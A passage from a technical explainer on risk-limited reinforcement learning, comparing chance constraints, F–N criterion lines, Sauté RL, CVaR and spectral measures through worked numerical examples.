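The same thing can happen within a run. Once the speeding robot has spent more than 100 steps above the speed limit, the run counts as bad, and further speeding does not affect the constraint. If speeding earns reward, the best policy is to speed for the remaining steps.

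Lowering p makes such runs rarer but does not limit their cost. A designer who cares about severity can instead set several cost thresholds, with a lower permitted probability of exceeding each higher one.

### F–N lines

Engineers do this for accidents that can kill many people. An F–N curve shows, for every number of deaths N, the yearly frequency F of accidents with N or more deaths. It is Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve with deaths as the damage and frequencies in place of probabilities. A criterion line then sets the highest acceptable frequency at each N:

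F(N) ≤ L / Nᵃ

where L is the permitted frequency of accidents with at least one death and a sets how quickly the permitted frequency falls. On a graph with logarithmic scales this is a straight line with slope −a, and a system is acceptable if its curve never rises above it.

With a = 1, frequency times deaths is the same everywhere on the line, so a single type of accident carries the same risk at any point on it, as Høj notes in *F-N Criterion lines*. The Dutch reference level for industrial sites corresponds to a = 2, which permits fewer expected deaths from large accidents than from small ones. A risk-neutral regulator would have no reason to make that distinction, so a line steeper than −1 expresses risk aversion.

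The same kind of line for costs would require P(C ≥ c) ≤ L/cᵃ at every cost c. The steady policy passes if L is at least 10ᵃ, and the gambling policy passes if L is at least 0.01 × 900ᵃ. With a = 1, these thresholds are 10 and 9, so the gambling policy passes more easily, as it does under an expected-cost limit. With a = 2, they are 100 and 8,100, so any L between them admits only the steady policy. The gambling policy now also needs a larger L if the disaster costs more.

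### Evans and Verlander's critique

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, objected that these lines can give unreasonable and inconsistent results. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, set out the argument. An F–N line judges a system by a single number, the highest ratio of its curve to the line:

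v = max F(N) / C(N)

where C(N) is the permitted frequency. The system is tolerable if v is at most 1, and the rest of the curve has no influence on the verdict.

This can be unreasonable. Suppose the line is C(N) = 1/N, and one plant's curve touches it at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths. The plant is just tolerable, and its accidents kill 3.7 people a year on average. A second plant has only one kind of accident, which kills 1,000 people and happens 0.0011 times a year. It kills 1.1 people a year on average but is intolerable, because its curve is 10% above the line at 1,000 deaths.

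The inconsistency appears when a regulator combines systems. Evans and Høj take one system that kills 10 people 0.1 times a year and another that kills 100 people 0.01 times a year. If C(N) = 1/N, each system has v = 1 and is just tolerable. If the separate limits are added to give a limit of 2/N for the pair, the pair should also be just tolerable. But accidents with at least 10 deaths happen 0.11 times a year, against a limit of 0.2, so v is only 0.55.

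This leaves room for abuse, because the verdict can depend on whether the regulator counts the two systems separately or as one. If both kinds of accident became 50% more frequent, each system alone would be intolerable, with v = 1.5, but the pair would be tolerable, with v = 0.825.

Evans and Verlander recommend minimizing expected disutility instead. To calculate it, they assign a harm value u(N) to an accident with N deaths, multiply it by the accident's frequency, and sum over all accidents. These totals, and any limits on them, add up consistently when systems are combined. If u rises faster than the number of deaths, this is the same as averaging a convex function of cost, and someone again has to choose the function.

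A limit on expected disutility also allows a system to have more frequent catastrophes if it has fewer small accidents. A regulator who rejects that trade has a reason to keep a separate limit at each severity, despite the inconsistency. Regulators also do not always treat such criteria as binding. HSE states in its guidance that its policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, meaning risks of accidents that affect many people. It asks companies to take reasonably priced measures voluntarily.

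### Training with a probability limit

The most direct way to train an agent under a chance constraint is to limit the mean of an indicator for bad runs. Mestres and colleagues found that this tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal was too sparse. They therefore limited a cumulative cost based on the number of unsafe steps. This limit guarantees that the chance constraint holds if later steps are not discounted.

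Discounting worked better in the experiments, but it weakens the guarantee. For a 500-step run with a discount factor of 0.99, the formula allows a probability of failure up to 30 times the target.

Tangri and Calliess replace the probability with an upper bound calculated from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a run's cost. They introduced the method in January 2026 as VaR-CPO and later renamed it Canary. By Cantelli's inequality, the chance constraint holds whenever

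μ + σ√(1/p − 1) ≤ t.

This is the standard-deviation penalty again, with its weight determined by p. For a cap of 2%, the weight is 7. To estimate the variance, the algorithm adds the running total of cost to the state, as it would for a squared cost. The bound is valid only if the mean is below the threshold, so the algorithm first tries to lower the mean if it isn't.

Unlike the probability, the bound depends on how severe a bad run is, because it uses variance. With a threshold of 100, the bound on the gambling policy's chance of a bad run is 49%, although the true chance is 1%. Canary would therefore reject this policy under a 5% cap, even though the policy meets it. If the disaster cost 900,000, the mean cost would exceed the threshold.

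An agent trained this way can also learn from runs that stay below the threshold. If it uses some energy in every run, each run gives information about the mean and variance, so it can learn caution without running out of battery. It does not have this advantage with a policy like the gambling policy, because ordinary runs have zero cost.

One of the January experiments closely resembles the choice between the steady and gambling policies. An agent crosses a frozen lake on a grid of 16 tiles. A snow tile always costs 2. An ice tile costs 0.5, plus another 10 if the agent slips, which has a 10% chance of happening, so its mean cost is 1.5. The goal was to keep the total cost below 15 in 95% of runs. Six snow tiles always cost 12. Six ice tiles cost 9 on average, but in about 11% of runs the agent slips at least twice and the cost exceeds 15.

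An algorithm without a constraint and one that limited expected cost both chose the ice. A method that limited CVaR met the requirement on average but still had violations. Only VaR-CPO switched entirely to snow.

In the other experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to run as fast as possible without emptying its battery in more than 10% of runs. With a large battery, the robot never emptied it under VaR-CPO, even during training, but sometimes did under the other methods. This is an impressive safety result, but it also means that VaR-CPO left the permitted 10% unused.

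The later tests of Canary used a 2% cap on three tasks, with 30 training runs per task that differed only in their random seeds. The policies were safe in 100% of cases on one task and 87% on each of the other two. They gave up a lot of reward, which is unsurprising because the weight on the standard deviation was 7, and a weight of about 2 would be enough if costs were normally distributed. On a navigation task, Canary did about as well as a method that limits CVaR.

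### A limit on every run

The strictest chance constraint sets p to zero:

P(C ≤ d) = 1.

The probability that a run exceeds the budget must be zero. With a budget of 10, the steady policy passes and the gambling policy fails, and it would fail even if its disaster happened only once in a billion runs.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give landing a plane as a case where a 99% chance of safety may not be sufficient. Their method, whose name is short for "safety augmented", works as follows:

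1. The agent starts each run with a remaining budget of d.
2. After every step, the algorithm subtracts that step's cost from the remaining budget.
3. The policy receives the remaining budget as part of the state, so it can become more careful as the budget runs out.
4. If the remaining budget falls below zero, a large penalty replaces the ordinary reward at every later step.

Costs cannot be negative, so an agent that has exceeded its budget can never get back under it. In theory the penalty for exceeding the budget is infinite, so any policy with even a tiny chance of doing so has an infinitely bad expected result. A policy with a finite expected result must therefore stay within budget with probability one. The method changes only the training environment, so designers can use it with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm.

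Sootla and colleagues trained agents to swing up a pendulum, using five random seeds for each algorithm and 100 test runs for each trained policy. With their method, three algorithms stayed within the cost limit in every test run, while the versions with Lagrange multipliers sometimes exceeded it. On a double pendulum, agents trained with a limit on expected cost favored the task from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the limit on average, but their costs varied widely between runs.

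On the double pendulum, agents that could not see their remaining budget left much of it unused and did worse at the task. Giving the policy this information also lets designers change the budget after training. Policies trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 kept to budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than policies trained only with a budget of 60.

In practice, the penalty has to be finite, so the guarantee is no longer exact. An agent may accept a very small chance of exceeding the budget if it earns enough reward in return. On the harder Safety Gym tasks, a few test runs still exceeded the budget. On the double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of bad runs, but penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more of them, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems.

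Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, apply the same idea to text generation. Each response is a run, each token (a word or part of a word) is a step, and the system tracks a safety budget while choosing among possible continuations. They prove that the ideal version is safe with probability one. In their experiments, 100% of responses were safe with the model Beaver-7B-v3, but 91.04% were safe with Alpaca-7B.

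### When no policy is good enough

Sootla and colleagues' theorem assumes that some policy has a finite expected result, which requires a policy that always stays within budget, and such a policy may not exist. Castellano and colleagues show how to calculate the smallest budget that some policy can stay within on every run, when each unsafe step uses 1 unit of budget. For each action, the calculation finds the smallest budget needed from each possible next state onward, and adds 1 if the step to that state could be unsafe. The action requires the highest of these totals. The calculation uses only whether each probability is zero, not its size.

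Suppose that at every step, whatever the speeding robot does, there is a one-in-a-million chance that a gust of wind pushes it above the speed limit. Over 1,000 steps, the smallest budget that any policy is certain to stay within is 1,000, because a gust could come at every step. With a budget of 25, no policy is acceptable, even though a careful robot would exceed the speed limit in only 0.1% of runs. An infinite penalty for going over budget would make every policy infinitely bad, so the agent would have no reason to prefer a careful policy to a reckless one.

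*Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (2025) explains that when random disturbances affect a system, designers generally cannot guarantee safety with probability one unless they make further assumptions, such as a maximum size for the disturbances. A natural compromise is to allow bad runs with a small positive probability p, but the limit then does not restrict how bad those runs can be.

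Even a positive p can be impossible to meet if a run never ends. If an agent has a constant one-in-a-million chance of an accident per step, its chance of having had at least one reaches 5% after about 51,000 steps and keeps rising toward 100%. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) shows that an endless run can satisfy a chance constraint only if the probability of a first violation falls fast enough over time. This can happen when disturbances fade as the system settles. Where the danger is constant, the designer has to set the limit for a fixed period, as engineering standards do when they state risks per year.

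## Limiting the average of the worst runs (CVaR)

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes account of how costly the bad runs are. It is the average cost of the worst share α of runs, and the constraint is

CVaR(C) ≤ d.

With α = 0.1 and a budget of 25, the worst tenth of runs may cost at most 25 on average. The steady policy meets this limit with an average of 10, but the gambling policy exceeds it with an average of 90. If the disaster cost 900,000 instead of 900, the gambling policy's average would rise to 90,000, while its VaR at α = 0.1 would stay at zero.

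Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, contrast VaR, the smallest loss in the worst cases, with CVaR, the expected loss in those cases. They find it strange that risk managers in finance usually ask for the smallest loss. Banking regulators also use their name for CVaR, expected shortfall.

### Averaging over the worst share

Picture all the runs of a policy in a line, from the most costly to the least. Let VaR(u) be the cost at position u, where u goes from 0 at the costly end to 1 at the cheap end. CVaR is the average cost over the positions from 0 to α:

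CVaR = (1/α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u going from 0 to α.

*On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) proves that this integral agrees with other definitions of the measure, whether costs vary smoothly or take only a few values.

For the steady policy, every position has a cost of 10, so CVaR is 10 at every α. For the gambling policy, VaR(u) is 900 for the first 1% of positions and 0 after that. If α is at least 0.01, the integral is 900 × 0.01 = 9, and dividing by α gives a CVaR of 9/α. If α is smaller, every run in the worst share is a disaster costing 900, so CVaR is 900.

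| Worst share α | Steady policy | Gambling policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 900 |
| 1% | 10 | 900 |
| 5% | 10 | 180 |
| 10% | 10 | 90 |
| 50% | 10 | 18 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 100% | 10 | 9 |

The gambling policy has a higher CVaR than the steady policy at every α below 0.9. For any such α, a budget of at least 10 but below the gambling policy's CVaR allows the steady policy and excludes the gambling one, which no limit on expected cost can do.

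To calculate CVaR from recorded runs, sort them by cost and average the worst ones. Suppose a robot has completed 25 runs, and the three highest costs were 60, 40 and 30. The worst 10% is two and a half runs, so the third cost is counted at half its value and the average is (60 + 40 + 15)/2.5 = 46. Acerbi and Tasche round down to a whole number of runs, which would give 50 here but makes little difference in a large sample.

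### The average above VaR

People often describe CVaR as the average cost of the runs that cost more than VaR. This is correct if costs vary smoothly, but it can be badly wrong when many runs have exactly the same cost, as in tasks where most runs have no unsafe steps.

At α = 0.1, the gambling policy's VaR is 0. The 1% of runs that cost more than 0 have an average cost of 900, while the runs that cost at least 0, which are all of the runs, have an average cost of 9. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, call these averages "upper" and "lower" CVaR. The correct value of 90 lies between them because the worst 10% includes some, but not all, of the zero-cost runs.

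The upper version can fall when a policy causes more harm. Suppose a policy matches the gambling policy except that another 1% of runs cost 100 instead of 0. True CVaR rises from 90 to 100, but the average above VaR falls from 900 to 500 because the new bad runs are milder than the disasters. An agent trained to reduce that average could do so by causing moderate harm in runs that would otherwise be harmless.

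The lower version has a different fault in that it can jump when α changes slightly. For the gambling policy, it equals the mean when α is at least 0.01 and 900 for any smaller α. True CVaR has no such jumps, and for this policy it rises only from 891 at α = 0.0101 to 900 at α = 0.0099.

### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Computing CVaR from its definition requires finding the worst share first. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed how to avoid this step. For any number η, let

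F(η) = η + E[max{0, C − η}] / α.

CVaR is the lowest value that F(η) can take. Their first proof assumed that costs vary smoothly, and their 2002 paper removed that assumption.

To see why it works, raise η by one small unit. The first term rises by one unit. In every run that costs more than η, the excess over η falls by one unit, so the second term falls by P(C > η)/α. The slope of F is therefore

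1 − P(C > η)/α.

This is negative as long as more than a share α of runs cost more than η, and positive once fewer do, so F is lowest when η equals VaR. At that point, E[max{0, C − η}] is the excess over VaR averaged over all runs, and dividing it by α gives the average excess over the worst share α of runs. Adding VaR back gives their average cost. Runs that cost exactly VaR have no excess, so the formula remains correct even when many runs have that cost and only some of them fall in the worst share.

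At α = 0.1, the formula gives these values:

| η | F for steady policy | F for gambling policy |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 190 | 180 |
| 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 10 | **10** | 99 |
| 20 | 20 | 108 |
| 900 | 900 | 900 |

For the gambling policy, F is 90 + 0.9η when η is between 0 and 900, so its minimum is 90, at η = 0. For the steady policy, the minimum is 10, at η = 10. In the row for η = 0, both entries are the mean divided by α, and the gambling policy looks better. The ranking reverses because F is minimized over η separately for each policy.

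The formula also turns a CVaR limit into something close to an ordinary expected-cost limit. CVaR is at most d exactly when some η satisfies

E[max{0, C − η}] ≤ α(d − η).

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, use this to search for a policy and a value of η together. For a fixed η, the constraint limits the mean of a convex function of the agent's total cost. For example, with α = 0.1, a budget of 25 and η = 10, the mean excess of cost over 10 may be at most 1.5. This mean excess is 0 for the steady policy and 8.9 for the gambling policy.

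### Coin tosses and hedges

Under a CVaR limit, an agent has less to gain from choosing at random between two policies. F for the mixture is the weighted average of F for the two policies, but both must use the same η instead of each using its own. The mixture's CVaR therefore can't be below the weighted average of the two separate CVaRs, and it is often far above.

The delivery robot's best policy under an expected-cost budget of 10 takes the shortcut in one run out of 90 and has a CVaR of 100 at α = 0.1. A CVaR budget of 10 would allow the shortcut in only one run out of 900, and taking it that rarely earns less than taking the ordinary route. The ordinary route has a CVaR of 10, which meets the budget, so the robot should always take it. The ordinary route is also the best choice for every other α below 0.9.

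Random choices can still help in other tasks. In Yang and colleagues' two-step task, with its budget of 1.95, an expected-cost limit leads to policies that exceed the budget in at least 95% of runs. With a CVaR limit at α = 0.1, the best policy always moves once and moves a second time with probability 0.095, so it exceeds the budget in 9.5% of runs. Its mean reward is 1.095, compared with 1.95 under the expected-cost limit.

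Rockafellar and Uryasev developed the formula for investments. A portfolio's loss is linear in its holdings, so F is convex in the holdings and η together, and linear programming can minimize it. They tested it on a set of Japanese shares and options whose losses fit a normal distribution poorly. Adjusting the best single holding reduced CVaR at α = 0.05 from about 2,022,000 yen to 364,000, and adjusting four holdings at once reduced it to 37,000. The cost of a run is not convex in the weights of a neural network, so an agent's designer can still use the formula but has no guarantee of finding the best solution.

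One of the hedges in that experiment also shows how misleading VaR can be. Its VaR was negative, because with 95% probability it would gain at least 205,927 yen. In the other 5% of cases, the average loss was 1,183,040 yen.

### Coherent risk measures

In 1999, Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath proposed four conditions for a sensible risk measure. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, credit them with starting the modern theory. A measure ρ that meets all four is coherent. In terms of costs X and Y, the conditions are:

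- Monotonicity: if X is never more than Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every cost by a positive number h multiplies the risk by h.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain cost a to every outcome adds a to the risk.

CVaR is coherent, unlike the mean plus three standard deviations, which violates monotonicity because it can rank a policy with occasional zero-cost runs as worse than the steady policy. VaR meets every condition for coherence except subadditivity.

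Acerbi and Tasche overstate the case when they take these conditions as the definition of risk and compare measuring it any other way to using a barometer to measure temperature. The plain mean is coherent, so coherence doesn't require risk aversion. A reasonable designer may also reject positive homogeneity because they think that twice the harm is more than twice as bad. The exponential cost measure fits that view. At β = 0.01, doubling all the gambling policy's costs roughly triples the measure, from 441 to about 1,340.

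Monotonicity is hard to reject, because a measure without it can rank a needlessly harmful option as better. The case for subadditivity depends on whether the designer has to add up costs from several sources.

### Two units that fail separately or together

Suppose a company operates two robots, each of which incurs a cost of 100 with probability 4% and otherwise none. The company looks at the worst 5% of cases.

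| | One robot | Two that fail independently | Two that always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| CVaR | 80 | 103.2 | 160 |

A single robot fails in 4% of cases, which is less than 5%, so its VaR is 0. With two independent robots, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is more than 5%, so their combined VaR is 100. This violates subadditivity because the combined VaR is greater than the sum of the individual VaRs, which is 0.

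CVaR for one robot is 0.04 × 100/0.05 = 80. For the independent pair, both robots fail in 0.16% of runs, at a cost of 200. The rest of the worst 5%, which is 4.84% of all runs, cost 100 each. The pair's CVaR is (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100)/0.05 = 103.2, well below 160, the sum of the two robots' separate CVaRs.

In the last column, the robots always fail together, which happens in 4% of cases, and VaR returns to zero. A company that used VaR would therefore prefer the arrangement in which one fault disables both robots, even though it is the worst by CVaR.

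Acerbi and Tasche give a short proof that averages of the worst cases are subadditive. Suppose both robots operate for 1,000 days. Over the 100 days with the highest combined cost, neither robot's total cost can exceed its total over its own 100 worst days. So the average combined cost over those 100 days is at most the sum of the two robots' averages over their own worst days.

This means that CVaR limits on separate agents add up to a limit on their combined CVaR. If each of 1,000 copies of an agent has a CVaR of at most 90, their combined CVaR is at most 90,000, regardless of how their failures are related. At α = 0.1, a fleet running the gambling policy reaches this bound if all the copies fail at once, but its CVaR is only about 14,000 if they fail independently. A limit on each copy therefore caps the harm from shared failures, but it is no looser for an operator who prevents them.

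### Why banking regulators changed measures

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, began basing capital requirements for trading losses on VaR in 1996. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, it proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall in a 2012 consultation, and it adopted the change in a new standard in January 2016. The level also changed, from α = 0.01 for VaR to α = 0.025 for expected shortfall.

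The Committee's main reason was that VaR fails to capture tail risk. It shows where the worst losses begin but not how large they are, so a bank could hold too little capital against rare, severe losses. Acerbi and Tasche had given a further reason in 2001. When a bank sets aside capital for each of its branches separately, a regulator can be sure that the total is enough for the whole bank only if the risk measure is subadditive.

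If losses are normally distributed, the change makes almost no difference. VaR at α = 0.01 is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and expected shortfall at α = 0.025 is 2.34. The two rules differ when extreme losses are larger than they would be under a normal distribution. For the gambling policy, VaR is 0 and expected shortfall is 360 at the same levels of α.

The Committee kept VaR for checking banks' models. Banks still count the days on which losses exceed VaR, which is simpler than checking a predicted average of rare losses.

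### Protection against wrong probabilities

CVaR can also account for possible errors in the estimated probabilities. If the true probability of any outcome could be up to 1/α times its estimate, the highest possible mean cost equals the CVaR.

The mean is highest if one multiplies the probabilities of runs by 1/α, starting with the most costly, until the new probabilities add up to 1. The worst share α then has all the probability, so the mean is the average cost of that share.

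At α = 0.1, the gambling policy's disaster could thus have a true probability of 10% instead of 1%, which would raise the policy's mean cost to 90. A policy that costs 900 in 0.2% of runs and nothing otherwise has a CVaR of 18, so it meets a budget of 25. Its mean cost would stay within that budget even if disasters were ten times as frequent as estimated.

A CVaR limit is therefore an expected-cost limit with a margin for error. This should appeal to designers who are risk-neutral about harm but train their agents in a simulator they don't fully trust.

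However, the margin does not cover failures that the simulator cannot produce, because an outcome with an estimated probability of zero still has probability zero after multiplication. The margin also applies to whole runs, so it can be too small when errors in the probabilities of single steps compound. If a disaster requires ten independent slips and each slip is twice as likely as the designer estimated, the disaster is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as estimated, far more than a margin of ten covers.

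### Choosing the worst share

No calculation can determine the right α. Rockafellar and Uryasev list 10%, 5% and 1% as the usual choices, but these are conventions from finance with no particular connection to the harm an agent might do.

A designer can try to find α by asking what guaranteed cost would be as bad as a given gamble. For the gambling policy, that cost is 9/α when α is at least 0.01, so someone who would accept a guaranteed cost of up to 30 to avoid the gamble has α = 0.3. The same person might accept a guaranteed cost of up to 10 to avoid a disaster that costs 900 in one run out of a thousand, which implies 0.9/α = 10, or α = 0.09. Both answers are reasonable, but no single α fits both.

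Every alternative to the mean requires a similar choice, whether of a curve, a weight on the standard deviation or a highest acceptable probability. CVaR's α is a share of runs, which is easier to explain than most of these. A slightly wrong choice also matters less than with VaR, because CVaR changes continuously with α, whereas the gambling policy's VaR drops from 900 to 0 as α reaches 1%.

Designers can also set several limits at once, which Rockafellar and Uryasev call risk-shaping. For example, they might require the average cost to be at most 10 over all runs, 50 over the worst 10% and 200 over the worst 1%. The gambling policy meets the first limit with an average of 9, but exceeds the other two with averages of 90 and 900.

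### Risk neutrality inside the tail

CVaR gives every run in the worst share the same weight. Inside the tail, it is as risk-neutral as the mean. Four policies with a mean cost of 9 show the effect:

| Policy | α = 1 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 in 10% of runs | 9 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 900 in 1% | 9 | 90 | 900 | 900 |
| 9,000 in 0.1% | 9 | 90 | 900 | 9,000 |
| 90,000 in 0.01% | 9 | 90 | 900 | 9,000 |

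At α = 0.1, all four policies have the same CVaR, just as they have the same mean. A mean-preserving spread within the worst tenth of runs leaves CVaR unchanged. Reducing α separates more of the policies, but however small α is, a policy with a rarer and more severe disaster can have the same CVaR as one with a milder disaster. A smaller α also leaves fewer runs from which to estimate the average.

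CVaR includes only the worst share of runs. A policy that costs 10 in one run out of ten and nothing in the rest has a CVaR of 10 at α = 0.1. The steady policy, which costs 10 in every run, has the same CVaR but causes ten times as much harm on average.

Spectral risk measures address both complaints by weighting each run according to its rank by cost. The weights must average 1 and never decrease as cost rises. The mean gives every run a weight of 1, while CVaR gives the worst share a weight of 1/α and the rest a weight of zero. *Spectral measures of risk* (Acerbi, 2002) presents the weights as a way to turn an investor's risk aversion into a coherent measure.

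A simple spectral measure is half the mean plus half the CVaR at α = 0.1. It gives 10 for the steady policy, 49.5 for the gambling policy and 5.5 for the policy that costs 10 in one run out of ten. A designer could distinguish degrees of disaster by averaging the CVaRs at 10%, 1% and 0.1%. This gives 90, 630 and 3,330 for the policies whose bad runs cost 90, 900 and 9,000, respectively.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, propose spectral measures for training language models. They argue that the weights should depend on the use, since a medical system may need to tolerate almost no harmful output while a general assistant can tolerate more. This flexibility requires a larger value judgement, because the designer has to choose a curve of weights instead of one number.

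### Changing the penalty on excess cost

Optimized certainty equivalents generalize the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula instead. They are the lowest value, over all η, of

η + E[g(C − η)],

where g is a function that the designer chooses. With g(x) = max{0, x}/α, the result is CVaR. With g(x) = (e^(βx) − 1)/β, it is the exponential cost measure. A quadratic, g(x) = x + kx², gives the mean plus k times the variance, although the usual conditions on g exclude it because it penalizes unusually good runs. Measures that look unrelated thus differ only in how they penalize deviations from a reference cost. A g that curves upward, like the exponential, remains risk-averse even among the worst runs.

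*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) uses these measures as constraints on agents, but applies them to the rewards of individual steps to control risk at each stage of a run. This differs from limiting the worst runs. In the speeding task, the steady policy speeds in 1% of all steps and the gambling policy in 0.9%. Without discounting, the CVaR of a single step's cost is therefore at least as high for the steady policy at every α. The gambling policy's unsafe steps all fall in the same few runs, but this does not affect the measure.

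### Reversals of preference

Another drawback of CVaR is that it violates the independence axiom, so adding the same chance of a costless run to two policies can reverse their ranking. At α = 0.5, the steady policy has a CVaR of 10 and the gambling policy 18, so the steady policy is better by this measure. Now suppose that half of all runs end before the agent does anything and cost nothing under either policy. The steady policy still has a CVaR of 10, because the worst half of runs are those in which it acts. But the gambling policy's disasters now happen in only 0.5% of runs, so its CVaR falls to 0.005 × 900/0.5 = 9, and it becomes the better policy.

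The ranking has reversed, although the runs where the choice matters are unchanged. Every spectral measure except the mean can produce such reversals. The exponential measure avoids them because it ranks policies by an expected value. An agent that plans with CVaR before a run starts would choose the gambling policy here, but if it recalculated after learning that the run was going ahead, it would favor the steady one.

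## Enforcing a tail limit over many steps

A CVaR limit applies to the cost of a whole run, but an agent chooses its actions one step at a time. For expected cost, the Bellman equation relates the cost of the run to the choice at each step. CVaR has no such equation that uses only the current state. To work around this, an algorithm can give the agent information beyond the current state, return a policy that may not be the best, or limit a slightly different quantity.

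### A plan that changes during the run

Suppose a robot starts each run on standby and has to act in only 10% of runs. The other runs cost nothing. When it acts, it follows either the steady policy or the gambling policy. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of its cost depends on when one calculates it:

| | Before the run | Once the robot has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Steady policy | 10 | 10 |
| Gambling policy | 9 | 90 |

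Under the steady policy, the worst tenth of runs are those in which the robot acts, and each costs 10, so the CVaR calculated before the run is 10. Under the gambling policy, the disaster happens in only 0.1% of all runs, so CVaR is 0.001 × 900/0.1 = 9. A robot that plans ahead therefore chooses to gamble, but it switches to the steady policy if it recalculates when it has to act.

Giving both policies the same 90% chance of a zero-cost run has reversed their ranking, which violates the independence axiom. The mean cost falls from 10 to 1 for the steady policy and from 9 to 0.9 for the gambling policy, so their order by mean cost stays the same.

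A plan that the agent would later abandon in this way is called time-inconsistent. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give a similar example with gains. With probability 10%, an agent reaches a choice between nothing and a gamble that gains 1 with probability 90% and loses 2 otherwise. In the other 90% of runs, it gains 2. At the start, the plan to gamble has a CVaR of 0.7 at α = 0.1, and the plan to take nothing has a CVaR of 0. Once the agent reaches the choice, the gamble has a CVaR of −2 and taking nothing still has a CVaR of 0, so the agent abandons its plan to gamble.

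The Bellman equation fails here because it works backward from the end of the run. It first picks the steady policy, which is best when judged from the moment the robot has to act, and discards the other policy. It then computes a CVaR of 10 for the whole run and misses the plan that achieves 9, however accurate its estimates are.

### Measures that can be optimized step by step

Dynamic programming is the general name for this backward method. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, worked out which measures it can optimize exactly in undiscounted runs of fixed length. They allowed the algorithm to know the whole distribution of future totals in every state. Even then, a measure must have two properties:

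- Independence: if one distribution ranks above another, mixing both with the same third distribution does not reverse the order.
- Translation: adding the same certain amount to both does not reverse the order.

The algorithm needs independence because it chooses an action in one state without considering what would have happened in others. It needs the translation property because it chooses without knowing how much cost the agent has already incurred. CVaR has the translation property but lacks independence, and the reverse is true of the expected square of the total cost. Because the expected square lacks the translation property, a designer who uses it may refuse a gamble at first and accept it after enough cost has accumulated.

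The only continuous measures with both properties are the mean and the exponential measure, or measures that rank distributions in the same way. A continuous measure changes only slightly when the distribution changes slightly. The proof first uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to show that independence leaves only expected utilities, then shows that translation leaves only the linear and exponential ones. This result does not cover VaR, which is not continuous, but VaR does not have both properties either, because it lacks independence.

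The theorem covers policies that see only the original state and the step number, so it does not rule out optimizing CVaR by other means. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) uses the theorem's exception, the exponential measure. It computes the optimal policies for all values of that measure's parameter β and uses them to find good policies for VaR or CVaR.

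In the standby task, gambling scores best on the exponential measure at very small β and the steady policy scores best at larger β, so the set contains both. Comparing their CVaRs before the run then correctly selects the gambling policy. In larger tasks, the set may not contain the policy with the best CVaR, so the method is approximate, though it came close in the reported tests.

### Keeping an allowance

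Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that an agent can optimize CVaR exactly if it also knows its running total. Their method relies on Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. For costs without discounting, it works as follows:

1. Choose a value of η and give the agent an allowance of that size.
2. Subtract each step's cost from the allowance, and include what remains in the state.
3. At the end of the run, charge the agent for any amount by which it has overspent, which is max{0, C − η}.
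4. Use dynamic programming to find the policy with the lowest mean charge.
5. Repeat for other values of η and keep the policy with the lowest η + (mean charge)/α. This minimum is the lowest achievable CVaR.

If the allowance falls below zero, the penalty grows in proportion to the shortfall, whereas Sauté RL imposes a huge penalty when its budget falls below zero.

In the standby task, an allowance of 0 makes the charge equal to the cost. The mean charge is 1 for the steady policy and 0.9 for the gambling policy, which gives the correct values of 10 and 9. No other allowance gives a lower result. When the robot has to act, its allowance is still 0, so it minimizes its mean cost and keeps to its plan to gamble. Gagne and Dayan describe the same commitment as a change in α, which in their example rises from 0.1 at the start to 1 when the agent reaches the second choice.

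The allowance can also make an agent less careful as harm accumulates. Suppose the robot must choose between a certain further cost of 10 and a 1% chance of a further 900. If at least 10 of its allowance is left, the certain cost adds no charge, so the robot should accept it. If none is left, the certain cost adds 10 to the charge and the gamble adds 9 on average, so the robot should gamble. The switch comes when about 1 unit is left. Since CVaR is risk-neutral among the worst runs, an agent that optimizes it stops accepting a higher expected cost to avoid disasters once a run has gone badly enough.

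When the goal is to minimize CVaR, there is an optimal policy that never randomizes and needs only the step number, the state and the accumulated cost. Chow and colleagues cite Bäuerle and Ott's work as showing the same under a CVaR limit, but this does not always hold when maximizing reward under such a limit. In Yang and colleagues' two-step task, the best policy under a CVaR limit sometimes chooses at random to use up the budget.

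The main disadvantage is the amount of computation required. The speeding tasks have only 1,001 possible totals, but discounting greatly increases the number because the order of the costs then matters. If each step costs 0 or 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, 20 steps can produce over a million different totals. The algorithm must also search over η. According to Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, such methods need much more computation in practice than ordinary dynamic programming.

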